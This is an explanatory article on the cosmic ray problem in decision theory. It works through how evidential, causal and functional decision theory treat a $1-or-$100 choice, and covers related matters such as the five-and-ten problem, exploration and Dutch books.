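# The cosmic ray problem: conditioning on actions that only a malfunction could produce

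## Judging an action by conditioning on it, and the five-and-ten problem

The cosmic ray problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose among actions. It concerns agents that rate an action by asking what the world is probably like if they take it. Suppose such an agent is almost sure that it will not take the better of two actions. If it did take that action, the most likely explanation would be a malfunction, such as a cosmic ray damaging its circuits, and a malfunction would probably lead to bad results. The agent therefore expects the better action to turn out badly and avoids it, which makes its original prediction correct.

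Soares and Fallenstein's technical report *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) briefly describes the scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gave the problem its name and its dollar amounts. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, includes a variant. The problem is an objection to one defence of judging actions by conditioning on them. That defence responds to the older problem of how to evaluate an action that the agent is certain not to take.

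### Conditioning and three decision rules

To condition on a statement is to revise all one's probabilities on the supposition that the statement is true. The probability of B conditional on A is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If 30 days in 100 are rainy and 12 of those 30 are also windy, the probability of wind given rain is 12/30, or 0.4.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges each action by conditioning on it. She supposes that she takes the action, revises her probabilities accordingly, and calculates the expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its revised probability. She then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is in effect the one she would most like to learn she had taken.

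Yudkowsky and Soares use an everyday case to show what is odd about judging an action by conditioning on it. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we hear that she took the $1, we suspect she had a reason. Perhaps someone nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

Suppose that on one day in 1,000 the man is there and she takes the $1 to sell to him. On one day in 10,000 he is absent and she takes the $1 out of absent-mindedness. On all other days he is absent and she takes the $100. Conditional on her taking the $1, the man is there with probability 0.001/0.0011, or about 0.91, and the $1 bill is worth about $909 to her. If she were instead given the $1 on a random day, regardless of what she was going to do, the man would be there with probability 0.001 and the bill would be worth about $2.

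The second calculation is an intervention, which sets a variable by hand so that the variable is no longer evidence about its own causes. EDT has a partial answer in this case because it also conditions on what the agent has observed, and an agent who looks around and sees no buyer will not count on one. That answer helps less when the hidden cause of the action is inside the agent, where she cannot observe it.

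Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by intervening on a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which uses Judea Pearl's methods, the agent finds the point in the diagram that represents her action, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value, and works out the consequences. Anything her action does not influence stays the same.

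Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, also intervenes, but on the output of the agent's decision procedure, which it treats as a mathematical function. This matters when something else runs or predicts the same procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin, a CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and defects. An FDT agent reasons that both players will do whatever the procedure outputs, so it cooperates. Philosophers dispute the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee's report on the FDT paper and explained why he thinks the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they do not know how to work out from observation which things in the world depend on a given procedure.

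The three rules agree whenever everything that correlates with the action is an effect of it, but they disagree when the action is also a symptom of an underlying condition.

### Certainty about one's own action

Textbook decision theory treats the chooser as separate from the problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons, the game responds, and the player never has to model themselves. A robot acting in the physical world is part of that world, so it is one of the objects it can reason about, and its own future action is one more fact for it to predict.

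An agent may be able to predict its own action very well. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, where a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. Standard Bayesian theory also assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program outputs on a known input. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should therefore know its choice before making it.

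Conditioning then breaks down. If P(A) = 0, then P(A and B) = 0 as well, and

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0,

which has no value. The agent wants to know how good the other action would be, and the formula returns nothing to compare.

Yudkowsky and Soares patch the rule in their formal statement of EDT by leaving out any action with probability zero. The patched rule always gives an answer, but the answer may not depend on how much money each action yields. An agent who is certain she will take the $1 has no other action left to consider, so she takes the $1. If she had been certain she would take the $100, she would have taken that instead, and her certainty would have been just as accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with making the general point in 1977 that extreme enough prior probabilities can make an EDT agent take any action, regardless of what she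 knows about the world.

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Spohn argued that two leading decision models, one of them Richard Jeffrey's, were inadequate because they assign probabilities to the agent's own acts. On this view, an agent has no use for a forecast of a choice that is hers to make. Dropping these probabilities would remove the difficulty, but EDT needs them as long as it computes conditional probabilities by the formula above, which divides by P(A). A ban on such forecasts is also hard to reconcile with a program that can read its own source code and work out what it will do.

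### The five-and-ten problem

A programmer would notice the error if a calculation produced 0/0. The five-and-ten problem leads to a worse result, even though the agent in it never divides.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the faulty reasoning, in which the agent argues that it always takes the most money, so if it takes the $5, the $5 must be the larger sum, and it should therefore take the $5. This argument is easy to reject in English, but the formal version is harder to dismiss. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop, identifies the formal problem in an agent design by Vladimir Slepnev. For each action, Slepnev's agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take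 this action, I get this much", and then takes the action with the highest amount.

Demski and Garrabrant reduce the problem to two small programs, one for the universe and one for the agent. In outline:

```
U():                       (the universe)
    if A() = 5,  return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10

A():                       (the agent)
    search, up to a time limit, for a proof that
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
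        for some x, y among 0, 5, 10 with x > y
    proof found:     return 5
    no proof found:  return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own source code and the other's through a standard trick called quining. The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the $5. This is surprising because the universe pays out whatever the agent takes, so one would expect the agent to find no proof that the $5 is better and to fall back on the $10.

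The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X is provable". Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove, though one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every statement. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its announcement *New report* (2015), the theorem matters because it captures the basic self-reference in an algorithm that counts its own output as part of the universe.

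To apply it, let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent takes 10, the universe returns 0". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search turns up a proof with x greater than y (here x = 5 and y = 0), so the agent returns 5.
3. Since the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "the agent takes 10" is false. An "if … then" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
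5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 used only the source code of the two programs, and the proof system can carry them out for itself. This gives □(□P → P).
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Strictly, "provable" here must mean provable within the agent's time limit, but a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length if the limit is large enough.

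The agent never believes anything false. The statement "If the agent takes 10, the universe returns 0" is logically true because the agent does not take 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of this statement a spurious proof. More thinking will not help, since the agent finds the proof by thinking more.

One commenter on *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), the online version of this material, objected that the example program is not designed to maximise anything, so its choice of 5 does not show a failure. Demski agreed that the program does not compute a maximum. But he replied that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent by accident, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it.

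The same argument does not prove that the agent takes 10, because the code treats the two actions differently. The agent returns 5 if it finds a proof, but returns 10 only if it fails to find one. Proving within the system that no such proof exists would amount to proving that the system is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the two actions were swapped in the code, the agent would take the $10 for an equally bad reason.

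A fairer design would accept the first proof it found about both actions and then take the better action. If it searches short proofs first, this agent takes the $10 in the simple universe above, where the honest proof is very short. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, pointed out that this success is fragile. Adding a long, pointless calculation to the branch of the universe program that pays 10 lengthens the honest proof, which must include that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip the branch and stay about as short as before.

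How much the agent must know about itself depends on its design. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, went through the argument line by line for an agent like Slepnev's. He found that two steps require the agent to know its search order, because it must be sure that it would reach "10 yields 0" before any other statement about what 10 yields. Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair in which the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, takes that action at once. A sound proof system can then never contain such a proof. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for the class of agents he studied, only a search order with this effect guarantees the best choice. He still found the repair unappealing because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and he warned that the method does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

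### Spurious counterfactuals

An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. A spurious counterfactual is one that wrongly marks an action as bad and so keeps the agent from taking it. Only an error in that direction can persist. One can also derive a large payoff from the false supposition that the agent takes the action, but an agent that believed in this payoff would take the action, making the supposition true.

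The five-and-ten problem can also arise without proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements. Suppose one program starts with most of the money and bets that, if the agent takes the 10, the payoff will be poor. The agent consults the market and takes the 5. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the program loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. In this worst case, an agent can keep learning indefinitely without ever correcting the mistake, because the evidence that would correct it comes only from taking the 10. The example shows that some logical inductors behave this way, but not that a typical one would.

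People seem immune to the five-and-ten problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what taking the $5 would mean ("I'd have to be blind!"), but Demski and Garrabrant observe that these ideas do no harm because they count against the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief does harm because it counts against the better one.

The natural reply is that this problem depends on a certainty no real agent has. A program may know all of its own source code and still not know that the hardware will run it correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the standard defence of EDT as the claim that even an agent who fully expects to take the $1 should allow that a cosmic ray might strike her brain at the crucial moment and make her take the $100. P(A) may then be as low as one in a trillion, but it is not zero, so the division is defined and EDT can compare the value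 of taking the $100 with the value of taking the $1.

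## The cosmic ray problem, worked through with numbers

If an agent expects to take the $1, the chance of a cosmic ray lets EDT assign a value to taking the $100, but that value is for getting $100 along with a brain injury from the ray.

### Where the problem comes from

Soares and Fallenstein made this point in a single paragraph, without naming the scenario or giving figures. Their agent is almost certain to take the worse action and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the better action, it has been compromised and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so evidential reasoning may rank the worse action first. They blame spurious correlations, because conditioning brings in facts about what could cause the action when the agent wants to know what the action would cause.

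MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (April 2017) is an edited exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, who suspected that many problems involving perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares replied that a decision theory should cope with apparent contradictions, and gave an example in which an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray hits her and reverses her choice, and if it does, she also faces a $1,000 trip to the emergency room. Soares stipulated that she knows she takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits her.

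Six months later Yudkowsky and Soares published the example as Dilemma 6 of their paper. An agent must take $1 or $100. With vanishingly small probability, a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. This version omits the stipulation about what she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe what happens if their EDT agent, Eve, has a model of the world in which she almost always takes the $1. She then takes the $1 for fear of cosmic rays, and her fear is accurate, because on the rare occasions when she takes the $100 she loses $900 overall.

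Demski and Garrabrant replaced the bills with two paths. The agent is confident that it almost always goes left. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They write that if this reasoning is why the agent always goes left, the agent has gone wrong. They cite the April exchange as "Bensinger 2017". Rob Bensinger edited it, but the example in it is Soares's. Demski and Garrabrant add the general lesson that uncertainty can make a conditional probability well defined without making it reasonable.

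### The calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares give no numerical probabilities, but their description is enough to work out how small Eve's expectation of taking the $100 has to be. Let r be the probability that a ray reverses her choice, and let q be her credence that she is disposed to take the $100, meaning that she will take it unless a ray interferes. Assume that rays are equally likely whatever her disposition, and that she always finds out if one has struck. There are four possible results.

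| | She ends up with the $1 | She ends up with the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take the $1 | $1 (no ray) | −$900 (ray) |
| Disposed to take the $100 | −$999 (ray) | $100 (no ray) |

She can end up with the $100 in two ways. Either she was disposed to take the $1 and a ray struck, which has probability (1−q)r, or she was disposed to take the $100 and no ray struck, which has probability q(1−r). So

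P(ray | takes $100) = (1−q)r / [(1−q)r + q(1−r)],

and EDT values taking the $100 at

100 − 1000 × P(ray | takes $100).

The same reasoning for the $1 gives

P(ray | takes $1) = qr / [qr + (1−q)(1−r)],

and a value of 1 − 1000 × P(ray | takes $1).

The $100 is worth $99 more than the $1, so EDT takes it only if the first probability exceeds the second by less than 99/1000, or 0.099. When q and r are both small, P(ray | takes $1) is close to zero and P(ray | takes $100) is close to r/(r+q). The condition becomes r/(r+q) < 0.099, which rearranges to

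q > (0.901/0.099) r, or about 9.1r.

With r at one in a million, the values are as follows.

| q | P(ray), given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 | Value of taking the $1 | EDT takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 | $100 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | just under $100 | just under $1 | $100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | about $9 | about $1 | $100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | about −$400 | about $1 | $1 |
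| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 | $1 |

Making the ray rarer does not remove the problem, because the agent's valuation depends on the ratio of q to r. If r falls to one in a trillion, an agent with q = 0 still values taking the $100 at −$900.

The threshold also rises with the hospital bill. For a bill of C dollars, it is about (C − 99)/99 times r. A bill of $99 or less could not trap the agent, because even if she were certain that a ray had struck, she would be no worse off taking the $100. A malfunction that cost her $1,000,000 would raise the threshold to about 10,100r, or roughly 1 per cent when r is one in a million. Demski and Garrabrant's version, in which the damaged agent goes insane, could therefore trap an agent that is much less certain of what it will do.

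### Two beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose Eve is sure that she is disposed to take the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had struck, so she values it at −$900 and takes the $1, as she expected. Now suppose she is sure that she is disposed to take the $100. Taking the $1 would then mean that a ray had struck, so she values it at −$999 and takes the $100, again as she expected. EDT is consistent with either belief and does not favour the one that makes her richer.

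An agent disposed to take the $1 could not discover her mistake from her records. Over a billion such choices, with r at one in a million, she would take the $100 about 1,000 times and end up in hospital every time. She would have no record of taking the $100 with a healthy brain. Her average result would be just under $1 per choice, compared with just under $100 for an agent with the opposite disposition.

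A low value of q is self-confirming only if it starts below the threshold. An agent with q = 0.00001 is 99.999 per cent sure that she is disposed to take the $1, but she values the $100 at about $9 and so takes it. If she can follow her own calculation, she should then raise q to nearly 1.

### How CDT and FDT reach the $100

A CDT agent evaluates each action as an intervention that leaves everything causally upstream of it unchanged. Whether a ray has struck is upstream of which bill she takes, so its probability stays at r whichever bill she considers. Taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1000r and taking the $1 is worth 1 − 1000r, so the difference is $99 whatever the values of r and q.

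If someone told this agent that, statistically, she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, she would take the $100 anyway, and the statement would turn out to be false. In the MIRI exchange, Soares treats this as the whole point of deciding, since a good decision procedure makes bad outcomes inconsistent with the agent using it. If an EDT agent is told the same thing and believes it, her belief makes it true.

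An FDT agent intervenes one step earlier, on the output of her decision procedure, and a ray may still reverse that output. If the procedure outputs "take the $100", she gets $100 with probability 1−r and −$999 with probability r:

100(1−r) − 999r = 100 − 1099r.

If it outputs "take the $1", she gets $1 with probability 1−r and −$900 with probability r:

(1−r) − 900r = 1 − 901r.

The first is larger by 99 − 198r, which is positive as long as r is below one half. Above one half, the ray would reverse her choice more often than not, so she would do better to aim for the $1. The CDT calculation leaves this out because it fixes the final action, after any interference from the ray. A causal decision theorist could avoid the discrepancy by intervening on the agent's decision instead. For the tiny r in the dilemma, the discrepancy doesn't change which choice is better.

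CDT and FDT both need more information than EDT. CDT needs a causal graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn one from observation and experiment. FDT needs a graph of everything that depends on the output of the agent's procedure, including things that depend on it logically rather than causally. That graph is easy to draw here, because the bill depends on the output and the ray does not. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for deriving such graphs, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can provide one.

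Schwarz thinks there is a more basic difficulty. Supposing that a procedure gives an output it does not give means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and he knows of no good model for doing that. Mathematicians who reason from a false supposition accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, "if my procedure outputs 'take the $100', I lose everything" is as acceptable as the correct answer. The same weakness allows the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. FDT gets the cosmic ray problem right because a person has drawn the graph for it.

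### Why would she expect to take the $1?

If r is one in a million, the argument against EDT works only if the agent is more than 99.999 per cent sure that she is disposed to take $1 over $100. An agent who likes money and can see both bills has no obvious reason to believe this. She takes the $100 if she starts with even a one-in-a-thousand credence that she is disposed to take it.

In his April version, Soares avoids the question by stipulating what the agent knows. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "pure statistical happenstance" as a possible source of the correlation. A trusted informant could also put her in this position, and so could a long record of her own past choices, if something else had caused them. The informant would have to be very persuasive, because if she thought there was even a 1 in 100,000 chance that the claim was false, she would take the $100 and refute it.

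So the problem shows that EDT lets a sufficiently confident belief about oneself override a plain difference in money, not that EDT agents usually leave the $100 behind. Discussing a different dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the decision theorist James Joyce for the complaint that a theory of rational choice should not depend on someone else working out the best action and persuading the agent that she will take it. That complaint has less force here because the agent needs only a little doubt.

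The tiny chance of a ray protects the argument from one reply. Schwarz rejects the claim that an EDT agent who is certain of an action must take it. He points out that many theorists deny that a conditional probability is undefined whenever the condition has probability zero, and he sees no reason why an undefined value should lose to every number. This reply works against the case of complete certainty, but in the cosmic ray problem taking the $100 has a well-defined value of −$900. Defenders of EDT take the underlying difficulty seriously. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, a post in a series arguing for EDT, Christiano (2018) described conditioning on the impossible as an important argument for CDT that he had previously left out.

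### Can self-knowledge rescue her?

Philosophers have two standard repairs for EDT, and both use what the agent knows about herself. One is Ellery Eells's tickle defence, which applies, for example, when a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so smoking seems to be bad news. But an agent who notices her own desire to smoke (the "tickle") already has that news, and she learns nothing more about the lesion by going on to smoke.

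In the cosmic ray problem, this kind of self-knowledge makes matters worse. If Eve learns for certain by introspection that she is disposed to take the $1, then q is 0, and taking the $100 is perfect evidence of a ray. If she can also tell that no ray has struck or will strike, taking the $100 has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives 0/0 again. The tickle defence works when the agent can observe whatever links the hidden cause to her action, but a ray that strikes at the last moment gives Eve nothing to observe before she acts.

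Richard Jeffrey's repair is ratification. An action is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other action has a higher expected utility. For this test to work, an agent must be able to decide on one action and perform another, which the cosmic ray makes possible. If Eve has decided on the $1, taking the $1 is worth $1 and taking the $100 is worth −$900, so the $1 is ratifiable. If she has decided on the $100, taking the $100 is worth $100 and taking the $1 is worth −$999, so the $100 is also ratifiable, and the test does not select between them.

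She could break the tie by comparing the values of the two decisions, which would give FDT's figures of 100 − 1099r and 1 − 901r. But she can't calculate both figures by conditioning if she is already certain she won't decide on the $100, because she would be conditioning on a decision to which she assigns zero probability.

These repairs have the same trouble when they let the agent reconsider partway through deliberation. If she learns that she was about to take the $1, she lowers q, and the $100 looks even worse. Soares and Fallenstein judged such repairs largely unsuccessful in general. Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps with the kind of dilemma they use against EDT, but they argue this in detail only for XOR blackmail. In that dilemma, a reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if either her house has no termites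 and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. An EDT agent pays, even if she knows herself perfectly, because paying is evidence that her house has no termites. XOR blackmail is the stronger objection to EDT because it does not depend on an extreme belief about what the agent will do.

### Does the check-up matter at all?

One can object that the hospital bill should not affect the choice. A ray is just as likely to strike an agent who means to take the $1 as one who means to take the $100. The expected cost of the check-up is therefore $1,000 × r either way, and taking the $100 is clearly better.

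The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the agent's intentions, whereas EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it conditions on her action. In this dilemma, the action is the bill she ends up taking, which is evidence about rays. The dilemma's wording leaves some doubt about this, because "do the opposite of what she would have done otherwise" could describe a ray that redirects her arm or one that changes her mind.

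An EDT agent could condition on her intention, as the objector does. If the ray only redirects her arm, her intention is no evidence about the ray, and she will choose the $100 as long as she has any doubt about what she intends. But she then loses the standard defence of EDT, which is that the ray gives every action a nonzero probability. A ray that acts after she has formed her intention doesn't make the other intention possible, so if she is certain what she intends, she is dividing zero by zero again. A ray that can change her mind does make the other intention possible, but that intention is then a symptom of damage, and the hospital bill no longer cancels. Demski and Garrabrant's version is clearer on this point because the ray damages the circuits the agent reasons with.

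### Comparison with the five-and-ten problem

The cosmic ray agent and the five-and-ten agent both pass up the larger sum because of a belief that their own behaviour keeps true. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent proves the belief, and Löb's theorem forces the bad result. The cosmic ray agent bases her belief on accurate statistics, because she occasionally does take the $100 and loses $900 when she does. She didn't have to start with that belief, and the same rule would have led her to take the $100 if she had started with a different one.

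Uncertainty does not reliably solve either problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent who is only 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still apply the usual spurious reasoning within that 95 per cent. Unlike the five-and-ten agent, the cosmic ray agent has experience of taking the better action, but only from occasions when a ray had struck. To learn what the $100 is worth to a healthy agent, she would sometimes have to take it for a reason unrelated to brain damage.

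## Random exploration as a remedy

Epsilon-exploration gives the agent such a reason. The agent takes each action at random with some small probability, epsilon (ε), and otherwise does what it thinks best. Demski and Garrabrant write that if the agent plays similar games often enough, it can learn what its actions lead to, provided that the true environment is among the hypotheses it can consider.

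### The calculation with a 1 per cent exploration rate

Suppose a random device makes Eve aim for the $100 on 1 per cent of occasions and for the $1 on another 1 per cent. On the remaining 98 per cent she follows her disposition. A ray still reverses whatever she was about to do with probability r = one in a million.

The earlier formula still applies if q now stands for the probability that she is aiming for the $100 for any reason, including the device. Even if Eve is certain that she is disposed to take the $1, q cannot fall below 0.01. So

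P(ray | takes $100) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / [(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.999999)],

which is about 0.0001. EDT now values taking the $100 at about $99.90, where it used to value it at −$900. The $1 is still worth about $1, so Eve takes the $100.

The result depends on how ε compares with r. The values below are for an agent who is certain that she is disposed to take the $1, with r at one in a million.

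| Exploration rate ε | P(ray), given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 | EDT takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| one in a billion | 0.999 | −$899 | $1 |
| one in a million | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 |
| one in 100,000 | 0.09 | about $9 | $100 |
| one in 100 | 0.0001 | $99.90 | $100 |

Even once Eve prefers the $100, the device makes her take the $1 one time in 100, which costs her 99 cents per choice on average. A rate of one in 100,000 would also lead her to prefer the $100 and would cost only a tenth of a cent per choice. The rate she needs rises with the harm a malfunction would do, so whoever sets it needs a rough idea of how often malfunctions happen and how bad they are.

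Exploration also changes what she can learn from experience. If she chose the $1 in each of a million rounds, the device would make her take the $100 instead about 10,000 times, and a ray would make her take it about once. She could then learn from her records what the $100 is worth to someone with a healthy brain.

### Why the agent must not see it coming

This remedy fails if Eve can tell when the device is about to act. When she knows it will stay idle, she can ignore the results of exploratory rounds. Taking the $100 without the device would again mean that a ray had struck, so she values it at −$900 and takes the $1.

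Demski and Garrabrant therefore require that the agent be unable to predict its own exploration. Their first reason is that an agent that could prove it was not about to explore could also prove which action it would take, and the spurious proofs would return. Their second is that if the agent could recognise exploratory rounds, it could treat them as a separate case and never apply what it learned in them to other rounds.

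One proposal implements exploration with a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure of the one it will take. This extends the chicken rule, Nesov's repair for the five-and-ten problem, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it. *Troll Bridge* (2019), a post about a decision problem discussed further below, sets out a series of such rules. One makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero, and a looser one makes it take any action whose probability is below ε. The agent then explores without a random device, because it acts against any of its own forecasts that are too confident.

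### What random trials fail to teach

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant notes that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of pressing a world-destroying button at each opportunity, it would take 100 opportunities, on average, to press it.

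An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from harmless trials. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. A theft during random exploration may turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But an agent that steals routinely will look untrustworthy and will not get the job. The agent's record of its random thefts is accurate, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent stole routinely, which is what the agent needs to know.

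Garrabrant describes the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma. The agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict and imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent has not foreseen it and still cooperates, so the agent does better by defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off. The agent never connects its defections with the opponent's behaviour, because the two were unconnected on the exploratory rounds.

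This limit does not affect the original cosmic ray problem. The $100 bill is worth the same whether Eve takes it at random or by habit, and nobody is trying to predict her.

### Rare events and early exploration

Exploration matters especially for agents built on logical inductors, where bets about an action are void unless the agent takes it. If the agent almost never takes the action, little corrects the expectations about it, and the theory of logical induction leaves them more or less undefined.

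The cosmic ray problem is similar, since the value Eve assigns to the $100 also depends on a tiny part of her probability distribution. That part consists of malfunctions, whereas in a logical inductor it might contain almost anything.

A reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether the designer could fund extra traders to keep the market's probability for every action above ε. The reply was that this would not work, because a trader with a bad conditional bet loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action, whatever probability the market assigns to it. With real exploration, Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

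This solution stops working in Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or also take a visible $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. Its choice seems unable to change a prediction it already knows, so the agent takes both. The weaker predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty.

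Exploration does not help, because the predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore. The contents of the closed box are therefore unrelated to the agent's random choices, and in the agent's records, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more.

One proposal is to let an early, less developed stage of the logical inductor decide whether to explore. A weak predictor can follow that stage's reasoning, so when the agent explores by taking only the closed box, the predictor has already predicted this and filled the box. The agent can then learn that taking one box pays.

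But the agent makes its final choice at a later stage, when it also knows what it decided at the early stage. On an ordinary round, it knows by then that exploration has not happened and that it will not take the unusual action. That action again has a probability near zero, and its conditional expectation is as unreliable as before. The agent could instead rely on its expectations from the early stage, but it would then have to ignore whatever it had learned since.

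According to *Predictable Exploration* (2017), an agent whose exploration others can foresee may do well in problems like Newcomb's but will probably learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player can exploit predictable cooperation. The post proposes exploring over policies instead of single actions.

### Is exploration a hack?

Some critics think that a good decision theory should not need exploration. An agent that is still deliberating is unsure what it will do, since it may yet find a good argument for any of its options. On this view, decision theory should use that uncertainty rather than add random mistakes to make a formula well defined.

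Defenders of exploration point to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in machine learning in which a gambler has many plays on several slot machines with unknown payouts. Nearly all algorithms for this problem sometimes try machines that look inferior, because a good machine can look bad after an unlucky start, and the gambler can only discover this by playing it again.

The critics answer that the gambler explores in order to play better later. If Eve chooses only once, a random device can make her conditional probabilities more sensible, but she will have no later choice in which to use what she learns from it.

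The critics are right about the difference. Natural uncertainty would protect Eve while she was still undecided, but it shrinks as she reaches a conclusion, which may be wrong. If she becomes sure enough that she will take the $1, her remaining uncertainty is mostly about cosmic rays.

Treating exploration as a mathematical device, by adding a little noise and then letting it shrink to zero, does not work either, because the limit depends on whether ε or r is assumed to vanish first. When both are small, the value of the $100 is roughly 100 − 1000r/(r + ε). If ε shrinks to zero while r stays fixed, this value returns to −$900. If r shrinks much faster than ε, it approaches $100. Nothing in EDT determines which assumption to use.

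### The Dutch book argument

Causal decision theory (CDT) values the bills correctly whatever the agent expects to do. But Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, argued that an agent can lose money if its causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss.

Demski later generalized the argument. Let cdt(a) be the payoff the agent expects from an action a when it treats a as an intervention, and edt(a) the payoff it expects when it conditions on a. Suppose a has nonzero probability and cdt(a) is greater than edt(a).

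1. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a contract. If the agent does a, the contract pays cdt(a) minus the actual payoff. Otherwise it pays nothing. The agent is only making a forecast at this point, so it values the contract at P(a) × [cdt(a) − edt(a)] and will buy it for anything less.
2. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back at half price. The agent now judges by intervention. If it does a, it expects the contract to pay cdt(a) − cdt(a), which is zero. If it does anything else, the contract is void. It therefore sells.
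3. The agent has lost half the price of the contract, whatever it did.

If edt(a) is the larger figure, the bookmaker reverses the contract.

In the cosmic ray problem, the bookmaker can gain very little. A CDT agent takes the $100 and almost never takes the $1. Her expected payoff conditional on taking the $1 is −$999, but her expected payoff from intervening to take it is about $1. The difference is $1,000 and the probability of the action is one in a million, so the contract is worth a tenth of a cent, and the bookmaker can make at most half of that. Demski accepts that the loss shrinks with the probability of the action and disappears when the probability is zero.

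A commenter called Diffractor tried to apply the original argument to a version of the cosmic ray problem in which going left has a utility of 0, going right lowers utility by 10 and a ray lowers it by 1,000. Diffractor's bookmaker had to tempt the agent to go right, but a bet large enough to do this makes going right the sensible choice, so it is no longer a sign of a ray. Demski replied that the bets could be too small to affect the decision. He set the chance of a ray at one in a million and the exploration rate at one in a billion, and his bookmaker won 0.9 millionths of a unit of utility. Exploration had to be rarer than rays because more frequent exploration would have removed most of the difference between the two expectations.

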